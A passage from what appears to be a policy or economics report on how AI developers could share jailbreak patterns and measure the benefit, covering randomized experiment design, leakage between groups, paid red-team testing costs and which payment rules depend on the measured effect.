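The main difficulty is the small number of leading developers. If three of six are chosen at random to receive a batch, there are 20 possible choices. Even if the batch has no effect, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three chosen are the ones that improve most. With four developers, two of which receive the batch, the chance is 1 in 6. Extra test prompts make each developer's result more precise but don't reduce this chance. Repeating the draw for many batches helps, although a filter trained on one batch may also stop attacks in the next, which makes it harder to compare developers that received a batch with those that didn't.

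Patterns may also leak between the groups. A developer that is supposed to wait could hear about an attack from a customer, an outside researcher or a new employee. If half of the waiting developers get the pattern early, a true effect of 9 points will look like about 4.5, and the study will understate the benefit of sharing.

Some patterns are too dangerous to withhold for twelve weeks. An organizer would have to send those to every vulnerable developer immediately, leaving mostly mild ones for the experiment. Developers might put more effort into addressing severe patterns, so the average effect for mild ones could understate the benefit of sharing severe ones.

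When one technique stops working, real attackers try another. The organizer could pay skilled testers to attack both groups with equal time and money, then compare what it costs them to find a working jailbreak. If that cost rose from $300 to $900 among recipients and stayed at $300 elsewhere, sharing would have made attacks three times as expensive. That seems a better measure than the number of old attacks blocked, though it depends on the testers being about as resourceful as criminals.

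Secrecy makes spillovers harder to measure, because developers would have to show an organizer where their safeguards are weak. The test prompts also wouldn't stay hidden for long, because a company that hosts its own model can read them in its records. The organizer would need fresh prompts for each round of testing, or a promise from developers not to train on the old ones.

### Which payments depend on the measurement

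Some of the payment rules from earlier sections require an estimate of the sharing effect. Others need only costs, revenue or proof that somebody has done the work.

| Payment rule | What it requires | Does it need the sharing effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindahl prices | What a little more defence is worth to each developer | Yes |
| A reward for harm prevented at other developers | Harm with and without sharing | Yes |
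| A government subsidy that matches the spillover | Benefits to others, minus displacement | Yes |
| Compensation for a rival's losses | The losses, and how spending and sharing change the risk | Yes, to set the amounts correctly |
| Shapley shares of a filter's cost | The cost of the filter each developer needs | No |
| Equal fees or shares of revenue | A budget and published accounts | No |
| Repayment of the cost of documenting a pattern | Receipts and a check of the work | No |
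| Access only for developers that contribute | A record of who has contributed | No |

A court could also need to know the effect of sharing in a single case. If B sues A for failing to warn it about a jailbreak, B has to show that it would have used the warning in time. An average over many patterns and developers would be weak evidence of that.

The rules that don't require measuring spillovers also have weaknesses. If developers earn access by contributing patterns, they may send hundreds of trivial ones. Scoring patterns by severity helps prevent this, as long as developers don't score their own. A group that repays costs can divide the bill fairly and still spend too much on work that protects nobody. Membership renewals are some evidence of value, since companies that renew presumably think they get something for the fee, but they may be paying for a good reputation.

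The measurement only needs to be precise enough to settle the decision. Suppose documenting a pattern costs developer A $2,000, and the benefit to the other developers is between $10,000 and $500,000. Sharing the pattern is worthwhile anywhere in that range, and the developers can split the $2,000 in proportion to revenue. But if the benefit could be as low as $500, or the new filter could block enough legitimate work to cancel the benefit, they should run the two-filter test before paying for more patterns like it.
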